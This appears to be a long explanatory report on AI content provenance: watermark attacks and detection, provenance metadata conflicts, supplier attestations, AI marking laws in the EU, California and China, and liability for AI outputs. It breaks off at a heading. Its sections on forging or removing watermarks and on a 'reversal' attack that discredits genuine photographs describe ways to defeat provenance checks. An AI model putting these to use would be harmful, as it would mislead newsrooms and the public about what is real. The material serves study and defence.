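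Another defence is to restrict access to the detector, because an attacker who can query it freely can check whether each attempt has worked. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) offers a security proof for an image watermark against attackers with limited access to the detector. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the two proofs assume different attackers.

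But a newspaper can use a watermark only if it can run the detector. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone SynthID detector in October for content made with tools from Google and its partners. According to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026), it covers images and videos and will "soon" work with Apple's models.

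### Forged marks

An attacker can remove the watermark from an AI picture to hide its origin, or forge one on a genuine photograph to make it look AI-made. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* reports that, in tests of research schemes, one leaked marked image was enough to forge the mark on other pictures, and the detector accepted the forgeries with an AUC of nearly 1. *PGID* also reports that standard detectors accepted nearly 100% of forged images, although its improved method rejected many of them. These schemes add the mark during generation, while SynthID adds it afterwards, so the figures do not apply directly to SynthID.

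An attacker may be able to discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. Young and colleagues describe a "reversal" attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to the photograph. The tool correctly adds its mark, and a checker that reads only the watermark then reports the photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified. A city that had neglected its drains could use this attack to discredit a resident's genuine picture of a flooded street. A manifest that showed the original and the edited region would reveal that the edit was trivial.

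### Why a missing mark proves little

Suppose a picture desk receives 10,000 images, of which 2,000 are AI-made. Generators watermarked 40% of those, or 800, and 70% of the marks survive, so the detector finds 560. If it makes no false alarms, 9,440 images remain unflagged, and 1,440 of them are AI-made. An image without a detectable mark therefore has a 15% chance of being AI-made, down from 20% before the test.

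The 40% figure is close to the only estimate available, which comes from a survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues. It found that 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The survey counted generators, not images, so the share of images with watermarks is higher if the most popular generators are more likely to use them.

Wider use of watermarks would help more than more durable ones. If every mark in the example survived, an image with no detected mark would still have a 13% chance of being AI-made. If every generator used a mark and 70% survived, the chance would fall to 7%. The number of detectors the desk runs also matters, because companies use different keys. Under the example's original assumptions, if the desk's only detector covered half the marked images, the chance would be about 18%.

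These figures describe marks lost by accident. Someone who intends to deceive will choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, or try to remove the mark, so a missing mark is least informative about the pictures most likely to do harm.

A detected mark is much stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the rate of false alarms. At one in 1,000, a level Google uses in its benchmarks, the 8,000 photographs would produce eight false alarms, and about 1.4% of the images with a detected mark would be real. If there were no false alarms but someone had forged marks on 80 of the photographs, 12.5% would be real.

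An outsider without the key learns even less from finding no watermark. Desyatirikov tried to confirm Claude's watermark from the model's answers alone, using a published test in which the model repeats a sentence and chooses one of four words. The test varies the text just before the choice, which should change the preferred word if the model is watermarked. It worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked, but it found nothing in ten initial configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

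Experiments on the open model revealed one possible reason. If the watermarking software treats the text of the prompt as already used, it leaves a repeated passage unmarked. The test checks only that passage, so it cannot detect the watermark, even though the watermark works everywhere else.

A redesigned test found a shift in Claude's choices, but Claude refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions more often than others. This broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned verdict was inconclusive. After Anthropic marked two older models, one of them developed a similar shift without any refusals, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. Anthropic had promised a detection service in August, but Desyatirikov did not have access to it.

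### When a credential and a watermark disagree

A file can contain a valid credential and a watermark that contradicts it. Nemecek and colleagues made such files from their 500 watermarked AI images. They signed one set with manifests that declared the AI origin, and another with manifests that described only an edit in a photo program. Both sets of manifests were cryptographically valid, because C2PA's specification does not require a signer to declare that AI made an image.

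Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of the pictures to the public Content Credentials checking site. The site displayed it as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as edited by a person with the other. The site warned only that it did not recognise the researchers' home-made certificate, and it could not read the watermark.

The paper calls this "provenance laundering", and the case meets both conditions of the definition used here. The same thing could happen to the flooded street image without anyone lying. If the image service's manifest had already been lost, the freelancer's editing program might sign an accurate list of the crop and colour changes while the watermark in the pixels still indicated that AI was used.

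The proposed remedy is to read both records and flag any file whose watermark indicates AI but whose valid manifest does not mention AI. This rule classified all 3,500 test images correctly. But all of them were AI-made, so the test did not measure how often the rule would falsely flag real photographs. If the watermark is lost, only the misleading manifest remains, and the rule will accept the picture as authentic.

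A flagged conflict also needs interpretation. A real photograph that someone retouched with an AI tool could have the tool's watermark and a manifest that mentions only editing, without either record being false. A picture desk should treat such a conflict as a reason to ask the supplier for the original.

### Combining the methods

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together, assuming that a provider had created and signed the file in a secure online system. Of the 60 possible combinations of results they listed, 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the provider had signed and that its provenance statements were unchanged.

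All 20 combinations that gave high confidence did so in one of two ways. In one, the file still has a valid manifest whose hash matches the content. In the other, the manifest is gone, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches. Neither a watermark alone nor a fingerprint alone gave high confidence. The share of real files that would pass could differ from the one-third of combinations that did, since the combinations are not equally common. Young and colleagues expect most files to fail for now because so few have credentials.

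Both routes require an exact copy of the signed content, so the freelancer's cropped picture could give only a lower-confidence result. Microsoft's researchers recommend that public tools generally show only high-confidence results, and that forensic investigators have access to the rest.

That division suits a social media feed better than a picture desk. If a watermark led to a similar picture in an image service's records, the newspaper would have enough reason to stop printing the picture of the flooded street and contact the service. This check would work best against carelessness and casual deception. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat all three methods even when companies implement them well.

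## Supplier attestations and legal duties to mark AI output

A picture desk that finds neither a credential nor a watermark can still ask its supplier where the picture came from. The supplier's answer is an attestation, a statement about whether and how it used AI. Attesting can be as simple as ticking a box, and the freelancer who left the stock library's box empty in effect made a false attestation.

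An attestation is made by a person or company, so it can cover things no detector can read, such as footnotes typed into a report. A technical mark comes from software and doesn't rely on anyone's word, but it has to survive in the file. An audit is a check by someone other than the supplier, such as a library's review of the original camera file. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. The design agency could indemnify the newspaper against claims over the picture of the flooded street without knowing anything about its origin, and could pay in full without either of them learning who made it.

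### What buyers ask

An honest supplier's disclosures depend on how the question is worded. Adobe Stock's rules for work edited with AI depend on whether the tools changed a primary subject. Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, has instead required authors since September 2023 to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors need not declare AI tools that only refined or checked work they had created themselves.

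The two rules can apply differently to the same picture. A photographer who extends the background of a landscape with AI can leave Adobe's box unchecked. If the picture then becomes a book cover, Amazon's rule might require a declaration, depending on whether the new background counts as created or merely refined with AI. When the rule began, Amazon kept these declarations to itself rather than showing them to readers.

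Government buyers tend to ask suppliers about AI before the work starts. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Procurement Policy Note 02/24* (2024) suggests that public bodies ask bidders whether they used AI to write the tender and whether the service on offer includes AI. Neither question would have revealed the problem in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, where the client had agreed to one use of AI and the team later added another. To catch such additions, a contract would have to require suppliers to report each new use of AI during the work and list the parts AI produced at delivery.

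An AI bill of materials is an attestation about a software product. It lists the product's models and datasets in machine-readable form. CycloneDX and SPDX are the best-known formats. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has fields for a model's type, limitations and training, and can record which datasets a model was trained on.

A buyer could use such a list to find out whose model is behind a rebranded product. But the list describes the product as a whole, so it cannot show which model produced a particular answer. The supplier also has to rely on what its own suppliers reported, so a travel agency whose relay secretly substitutes a cheaper model would list the wrong model in good faith. A signature on the list would show who wrote it but would not correct the error.

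### When a false statement pays

A supplier who cares only about money gains by lying if

saving > chance of detection × loss on detection

Suppose a contractor saves $400 by using AI on a job that the client wants done by hand. The client has a 2% chance of finding out, and discovery would cost the contractor $5,000 in refunds and lost work. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100, so the contractor gains $300 on average by lying about it. Lying is no longer profitable once the chance of detection reaches 8% or the loss reaches $20,000.

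Audits raise the chance of detection. If an audit exposes half the false statements it examines, the client must audit about one job in eight to raise the overall chance to 8%. If it exposes nine in ten, one job in 15 is enough.

Raising the penalty has limited effect, though it looks cheaper because the client only has to change a number in the contract. A freelancer who has $5,000 loses no more under a $20,000 clause than under a $5,000 one, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to the client's interest.

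Larger penalties can also make clients less careful. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). Suppose an audit costs the client $50, exposing a lie is worth $1,000 to the client, and an audit again has a 50% chance of exposing a lie. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of contractors lie, because 0.10 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $50. If fewer lie, clients stop auditing and lying becomes profitable; if more lie, clients audit more and lying becomes unprofitable, so in equilibrium 10% lie. Doubling the loss to $10,000 would let clients cut their audits from 12% of jobs to 4% but leave the amount of lying unchanged. A larger penalty reduces lying only once the loss reaches $20,000, where the 2% chance of discovery without audits is enough to deter it. Below that level, clients can reduce lying by committing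 to a higher audit rate and keeping to it.

A duty to keep working files, such as drafts, layered image files and prompt histories, affects both sides of the inequality by making audits more reliable and forcing liars to fake the files. If audits then expose 80% of lies and the faking takes $150 worth of the contractor's time, the saving falls to $250 and the break-even chance of detection to 5%. Auditing one job in 26 would be enough. The $150 figure is doubtful because a model can also produce plausible drafts and sketches.

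Retained files matter most when a client wants to check past jobs. A contractor who lies on 20 jobs, with a 2% chance of discovery on each, has a 33% chance of being discovered at least once. If discovery costs the contractor $5,000 in total, the expected penalty is about $1,700, against savings of $8,000. If retained files let the client reopen all 20 jobs and recover $5,000 on each, the expected penalty rises to about $33,000, provided the contractor can pay.

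### Honest suppliers who are wrong

The inequality assumes that the supplier knows the truth, but an agency that hires four freelancers for one project may not. If each freelancer independently has a 5% chance of using AI without telling the agency, the agency's statement that nobody used AI has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of being false, even if the agency never lies. K&L Gates was in a similar position when it included another firm's AI-generated citations in a brief.

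The agency can promise that nobody used AI, or that nobody did "to the best of our knowledge". An unqualified promise makes the agency liable for a freelancer's lie, so it has a reason to check. The qualified promise discourages checking because it remains true as long as the agency doesn't ask. A better clause requires the agency to collect the same statement from every subcontractor and keep it. An investigator could then at least follow a chain of named people, although each of them has the same incentives as the agency.

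Strict promises also have drawbacks. A supplier who may have to pay for somebody else's undisclosed AI use can refuse the work, or protect itself by declaring that AI "may have been used" in everything it delivers. That declaration would be true, but the buyer could not use it to work out which deliveries involved AI.

### The duties and their dates

Lawmakers have added legal duties to these private promises. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several dates in the EU's AI Act. California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed and expanded the state's earlier law, SB 942.

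| Rule | Date of application | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by generative systems already on the market) | Providers and users of generative AI systems |
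| California, SB 942 | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January | Large AI providers and their licensees |
| California, AB 853 | 1 January 2027 for large platforms and sites that host AI systems; 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices | Those businesses |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system | Sellers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers |

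### Article 50: marking and labelling in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a generative AI system to mark its output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the details. Independent experts drafted it, and companies may sign it. Signatories must normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for pictures, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, so a caption or a footnote can lawfully leave the system unmarked.

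The compulsory metadata records whether AI made or altered the content. Signatories must sign it and, where the time is available to the system, time-stamp it, but they may omit the names of the system and the company. The Code also makes logging outputs optional and creates no general duty to keep prompts. With a fully compliant mark, the newspaper could answer its first question about the flooded street, whether AI made it, and still not know which model or account was used.

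The duty to mark covers the handover from the image service to the freelancer, but protection weakens after that. Signatories' terms of use or documentation must prohibit deliberate removal of the metadata, although the Code states that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". These terms bind the freelancer, who accepted them, but not the stock library, the agency or the newspaper, which have no contract with the image service. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation about good practice is enough.

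Signatories must also keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when someone feeds a marked file into a signatory's AI system. That would help if the freelancer edited the picture with a signatory's AI tool, but not with an ordinary photo editor. Signatories that run platforms or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve the marks.

The newspaper gains more from the detection rules in the European Commission's Code. Each signatory must offer a tool that checks for its own marks and give journalists and fact-checkers unlimited free use of it. The tool must provide a signed record of the result on request. The signatory must delete the uploaded file immediately after the check, which addresses some of the worries about exposing investigators. A picture desk still has to guess whose tool to try. The Code describes one possible solution, a "signpost", which is an openly readable mark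 that indicates which detector to use.

Article 50(4) also requires deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system other than for private purposes, to tell the audience when a picture, recording or video is a deep fake. The freelancer would be a deployer because the work is professional. But the Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles *existing* people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the model invented the street, the freelancer could argue that the picture resembles no existing place, though that argument would be much weaker if the freelancer had titled the picture with the name of a real town.

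The library, the agency and the newspaper did not use the system that made the picture, so under the wording of Article 50(4) none of them seems to have to label it for readers, even if one of them knows that AI made it. The Code encourages deployers to work with publishers and platforms to keep the label attached, but doing so at later handovers is still voluntary.

For text, Article 50(4) applies only to publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, nobody has to disclose AI use if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore lawfully publish an AI-written article under its own name without mentioning AI, once an editor has checked it. Doing so would meet both conditions for provenance laundering.

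The exception has a reasonable justification. Newspaper readers mostly need somebody to answer for errors, and the Code requires signatories without established editorial procedures to identify who is responsible and publish contact details. But the exception protects readers only as well as the review does, as Deloitte's footnotes showed. Signatories don't have to document individual reviews, so an outsider may find it hard to tell how careful a review was.

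### Articles 25 and 53: models inside other products

When a company builds a product on another firm's model, the company whose brand is on the product is responsible for marking the output. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that a provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and makes it available under its own name or brand. That company can rely on marks added by the model's developer, but under the European Commission's Code it remains responsible for the result. Developers who sell only the model are encouraged, but not required, to build a watermark into it.

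Article 53 helps the rebrander by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build on it. Prighter's *Annex XII* lists the required contents, including the tasks the model suits and its acceptable-use rules, release date and distribution methods. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

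Article 53 covers the handover from model developer to product builder, but it does not oblige the builder to tell customers whose model it uses. The documentation also describes a model and not its outputs, so a travel agency that buys through a relay could hold complete and accurate documentation for a model that the relay did not use.

*Article 25* goes further, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties, although a contract may allocate those duties differently. Suppliers of models, tools and other components must also sign a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This agreement resembles a compulsory attestation between supplier and buyer.

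The Digital Omnibus postponed the written-agreement rule and made breaches of it punishable by fines. The European Union said it delayed the rule because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. High-risk systems already on the market may be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

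The agreement also covers only one link in the value chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. Suppliers who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A written agreement can therefore be complete even if a component two steps back is undocumented.

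### California: contracts with licensees and duties for platforms

SB 942 applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers pictures, video and audio, but not text. The hidden mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable. California requires several details that the EU's Code leaves optional. With such a mark, the newspaper could identify the image service directly, and the service might be able to match the identifier to an account in its logs.

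The law also makes providers require licensees, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Providers who break the law face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

This rule covers the handover from a provider to a company that builds on its system, but not what that company's customers do with the finished pictures. The duty to revoke a licence also depends on what the provider knows, so a provider that never tests its licensees' output will rarely have to act. Revocation does not affect resellers who use stolen or pooled accounts, because they have no licence.

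AB 853 addresses a later handover, when platforms distribute the content. From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for provenance data. They must tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties apply only to data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body.

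That would make Instagram's apparent failure to read C2PA manifests a legal problem as well as a technical one. But a stock library is not obviously any of the four kinds of platform, and a design agency or newspaper clearly is not. For the flooded street picture, California's rules protect the provenance record at the image service and again if somebody posts the picture on a large social network, but the library or agency may already have lost the record by then.

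Starting on the same date, AB 853 also prohibits sites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly providing one that lacks the required marking. Users can often remove the marking code from open models after downloading them, so the rule will mainly affect people who run a system without modifying it.

### China: labels, declarations and a ban on removal

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require AI services to add visible labels to content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules also cover people who post AI-generated content, who must declare it.

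Platforms have to check uploads and use one of three labels. If they find the metadata, they label the content as AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares AI use, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but they detect other signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI. Unlike most labels, these show viewers roughly what kind of evidence the platform had.

The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and from providing tools to do so. This ban applies without a contract, unlike the ban on removal in the EU's Code, so it would cover a stock library or an agency. It would not cover a designer whose software accidentally dropped the metadata, and proving malice requires evidence about the person who removed the label.

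An AI service may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one. The service must explain the user's duties and keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the copy. The law therefore requires these copies to be linked to an account, which the European marking rules do not. But the record may no longer exist when someone needs it, because a suspicious picture can go unexamined for years, as one of SalamPix's apparently did.

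The measures cover the handovers from AI service to user and from user to platform. They do little when a library sells the picture privately to an agency and it then appears in a printed newspaper.

### Evidence on compliance

The marking duties in Europe and California are only months old, and the best measurements predate them. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and visible labelling of deep fakes in 18%. These figures are a baseline for judging the law, and both have probably risen since.

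The number of companies that have signed the Code is weaker evidence, because signing is voluntary and does not create a presumption of compliance. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had counted 266 signatories, with 103 for the section on marking and 219 for the section on labelling. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the marking section, and Getty Images signed both. Adobe and Shutterstock appeared on neither list, but they may comply in other ways.

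Evidence about attestations comes from scientific publishing, where the American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. It ran a detector over tens of thousands of submissions and found probable AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts from 2024, as *Nature* reported in September 2025. Fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed their use of AI.

If a quarter of the authors behind those abstracts had declared it and everyone else had answered no, about 18% of the papers with a "no" would still have contained AI text. A "no" would have lowered the editor's estimate only from 23% to 18%, making it weak evidence, much like a missing watermark. The detector makes mistakes, and some authors may have thought that polishing their English did not count. The figure also does not apply directly to stock libraries, because cancer researchers and freelance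 illustrators risk different things by lying.

Some of the legal duties are easier to check than others. A regulator can order a picture from an image service and look for the mark, or upload a marked file to a platform and see whether the label appears. The chance of detecting a breach is then close to one, and even a moderate fine can outweigh the saving. For the freelancer's duty to disclose a deep fake, the regulator knows no more than the stock library did. A fine increases what the freelancer loses if caught, but the chance of being caught stays at something like the 2% in the example.

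## Who is liable when the origin cannot be shown

Someone harmed by an AI output may never find out which system made it, even if the rules required the output to be marked. It can then seem that there is nobody to sue. This conclusion rests on three premises: a claim needs an identifiable defendant, intermediaries hide the parties further up the chain, and the party the injured person can identify often lacks the control to be at fault or the money to pay. If all three hold, a company could escape liability by putting enough intermediaries between itself and the people its product affects.

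*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) defends a version of this argument for AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them take actions. It argues that law and morality both require "an identifiable causal agent", and that when an AI agent does harm, each party points to another until no one is held responsible.

The main objection is that the law can hold the nearest party liable and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers. The injured person then only needs to know who they dealt with. How well this works depends on the kind of loss, the contracts along the chain, and how much money the nearest party has.

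### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case as a small claim and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the C$979.48 the reduced fares would have cost.

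The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. None of these depends on who built the chatbot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal named no model or supplier in its decision. Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

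The lack of documents hurt Air Canada more than it hurt Moffatt. The airline relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 a flight, reasoning that the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and a company that cannot explain why it has no record of a chatbot's answers might face one too.

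The decision has little authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem "rather superficially". But the decision applied the ordinary rule that a business must take reasonable care over what it tells customers. A claim needs a defendant, but that defendant need not be the company whose system produced the output.

### Suing the supplier

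Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them turned him down, often within minutes. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, recounts that Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 without naming any of the employers as defendants.

US federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims that Workday's software disadvantaged protected groups, regardless of intent, proceed. She allowed these on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*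 quotes Lin's reasoning that an employer cannot "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" hiring to someone else.

Agency law normally requires the customer to have control over the agent, yet Workday's customers cannot inspect its decision rules. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the customer never uses it. Employers keep that right because they can override a rejection, switch off a feature or end the contract. If Chang is correct, this weakens the premise that the visible party lacks control, since an employer that cannot explain why the software rejected someone could still have had a person read the application.

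The case is still at an early stage despite its age. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Two months later she added features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology, but Lin looked at whether the software scored, ranked or screened applicants, regardless of its brand.

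Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of Mobley's recent amendments, including claims under California law. In July she also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court had decided by then whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

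Mobley could sue Workday because he knew that the employers used it. Claims Journal reports that experts think there are few such lawsuits partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI. The agency theory may also cover only the first supplier. Chang would exclude companies that provide a mere tool, such as a spreadsheet program, and publishers of open models that employers run themselves. If a screening company built its product on another firm's general-purpose model, the other firm might well count as a toolmaker too.

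Even when the origin is fully documented, no one may be liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case decided by a Georgia court in May 2025, OpenAI won even though everyone agreed that ChatGPT had written the false statement. Chang explains the result by noting that the journalist who asked the question recognised the answer as false within about 90 minutes, and so remained the one making the decisions.

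### Making suppliers give names

Intermediaries often hide an upstream party by not answering questions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives them a reason to answer. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product and, according to its preamble, this includes software used over the internet.

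Liability starts with the manufacturer. A company is the manufacturer if it develops the product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it and presents itself as the maker. A company that sells another firm's AI system as its own is therefore liable as its manufacturer. Replacing the AI origin with an intermediary's name is one half of provenance laundering, but here it gives the injured person someone to sue. The developer of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, so can the importer.

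If the injured person cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, they can then ask a distributor to name one, or the distributor that supplied it. A distributor that fails to do so within one month becomes liable itself. If it names its supplier, the injured person can ask that supplier the same question. With three distributors in the chain, the search should take about three months, and it ends either at a company that is liable anyway or at a distributor that has lost its records and must pay. An online marketplace has the same duty if it leads consumers to believe it is supplying the product itself.

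The three-year limit for suing begins only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company, so a slow search for that company need not use up the time. However, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

The rule rewards distributors for keeping good records, but it does not guarantee that anybody can pay, because a distributor escapes liability by naming a company even if that company has no money.

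The European Union also addressed missing evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

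The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never kept logs may have nothing to disclose, so the duty could encourage companies to keep fewer logs. The presumption for technically difficult cases would then help only claimants who already have enough evidence to show that a defect is likely. The duty also applies only to defendants, so it doesn't require a relay that nobody has sued to disclose its records.

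Hu and colleagues raise a more difficult problem, in which an agent combines several tools that each passed a safety review and causes harm that none would have caused alone. They argue that nobody can be held liable because nobody manufactured the combination. That argument seems too strong where one company assembled and sold the agent, since that company is the manufacturer. It is more persuasive where a user assembled the agent from separately published tools. Even then, the directive requires courts to consider how other products might foreseeably affect the one in question, so a toolmaker could be liable for a dangerous combination it should have expected. If the combination was unforeseeable, the user might bear the loss.

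### What the directive leaves out

The new rules cover only products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive they replace still governs earlier products. Some older guides give 9 December, the date in the original text. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it, closing a one-day gap in which neither directive would have applied. Courts will have to decide how to treat an AI service that went on sale before the cutoff and has received updates ever since.

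The larger restriction is on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. An injured person can claim earnings lost because of the injury, but someone who has lost only money (purely economic loss) cannot claim.

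| Loss | Could the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Faulty medical software injures a patient | Yes |
| A personal assistant agent deletes family photographs | Yes |
| A contractor's agent deletes a company's customer records | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
| Moffatt's overpaid fares | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Mobley's rejected job applications | No, because discrimination is not on the list |
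| A newspaper's reputation after it prints an invented reading list | No, because reputation is not on the list |

The image generator is a product, but the picture of the flooded street is not, because the directive's preamble excludes the content of media files. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The one-month rule is the best legal tool for finding a hidden supplier, but it would not have applied to any of the documented losses from stock pictures, syndicated text or consultants' reports. A claimant has to use national contract or negligence law for those losses.

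The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, was meant to help with such claims. It covered fault-based claims for any kind of loss that national law recognised, including companies' losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before a lawsuit began, which would have helped claimants work out whom to sue. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Hu and colleagues discuss the proposal as if it were still under consideration.

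### The defence that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company that admits its AI agent did the damage can therefore no longer argue in its defence that nobody was in control of it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

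The California bill is narrow. The plaintiff must still establish liability on some other basis. The Legislature's analysis of the bill summarises one such basis, California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The defendant can still contest causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defendant can also present evidence that other parties were at fault.

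A defendant can reduce what the plaintiff receives by blaming a party that has vanished. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for an injury to the company that deployed an agent and 40% to a relay nobody can find. The plaintiff is awarded $100,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $50,000 for pain and distress. Under a California rule from 1986, the company may have to pay all of the economic loss but only 60% of the award for pain and distress. It would then pay $100,000 + 0.6 × $50,000 = $130,000, and the plaintiff would probably never receive the other $20,000.

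California has occasionally let people sue without proving who made the product that hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), daughters harmed by a drug their mothers had taken while pregnant could not establish decades later which of many companies had made the pills. The state's supreme court allowed a claim against companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. A court would probably be reluctant to apply this rule to an AI output of unknown origin. The drug companies had all sold the same drug, but AI models differ, and only one provider's model may have had the fault.

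### One deletion, four companies

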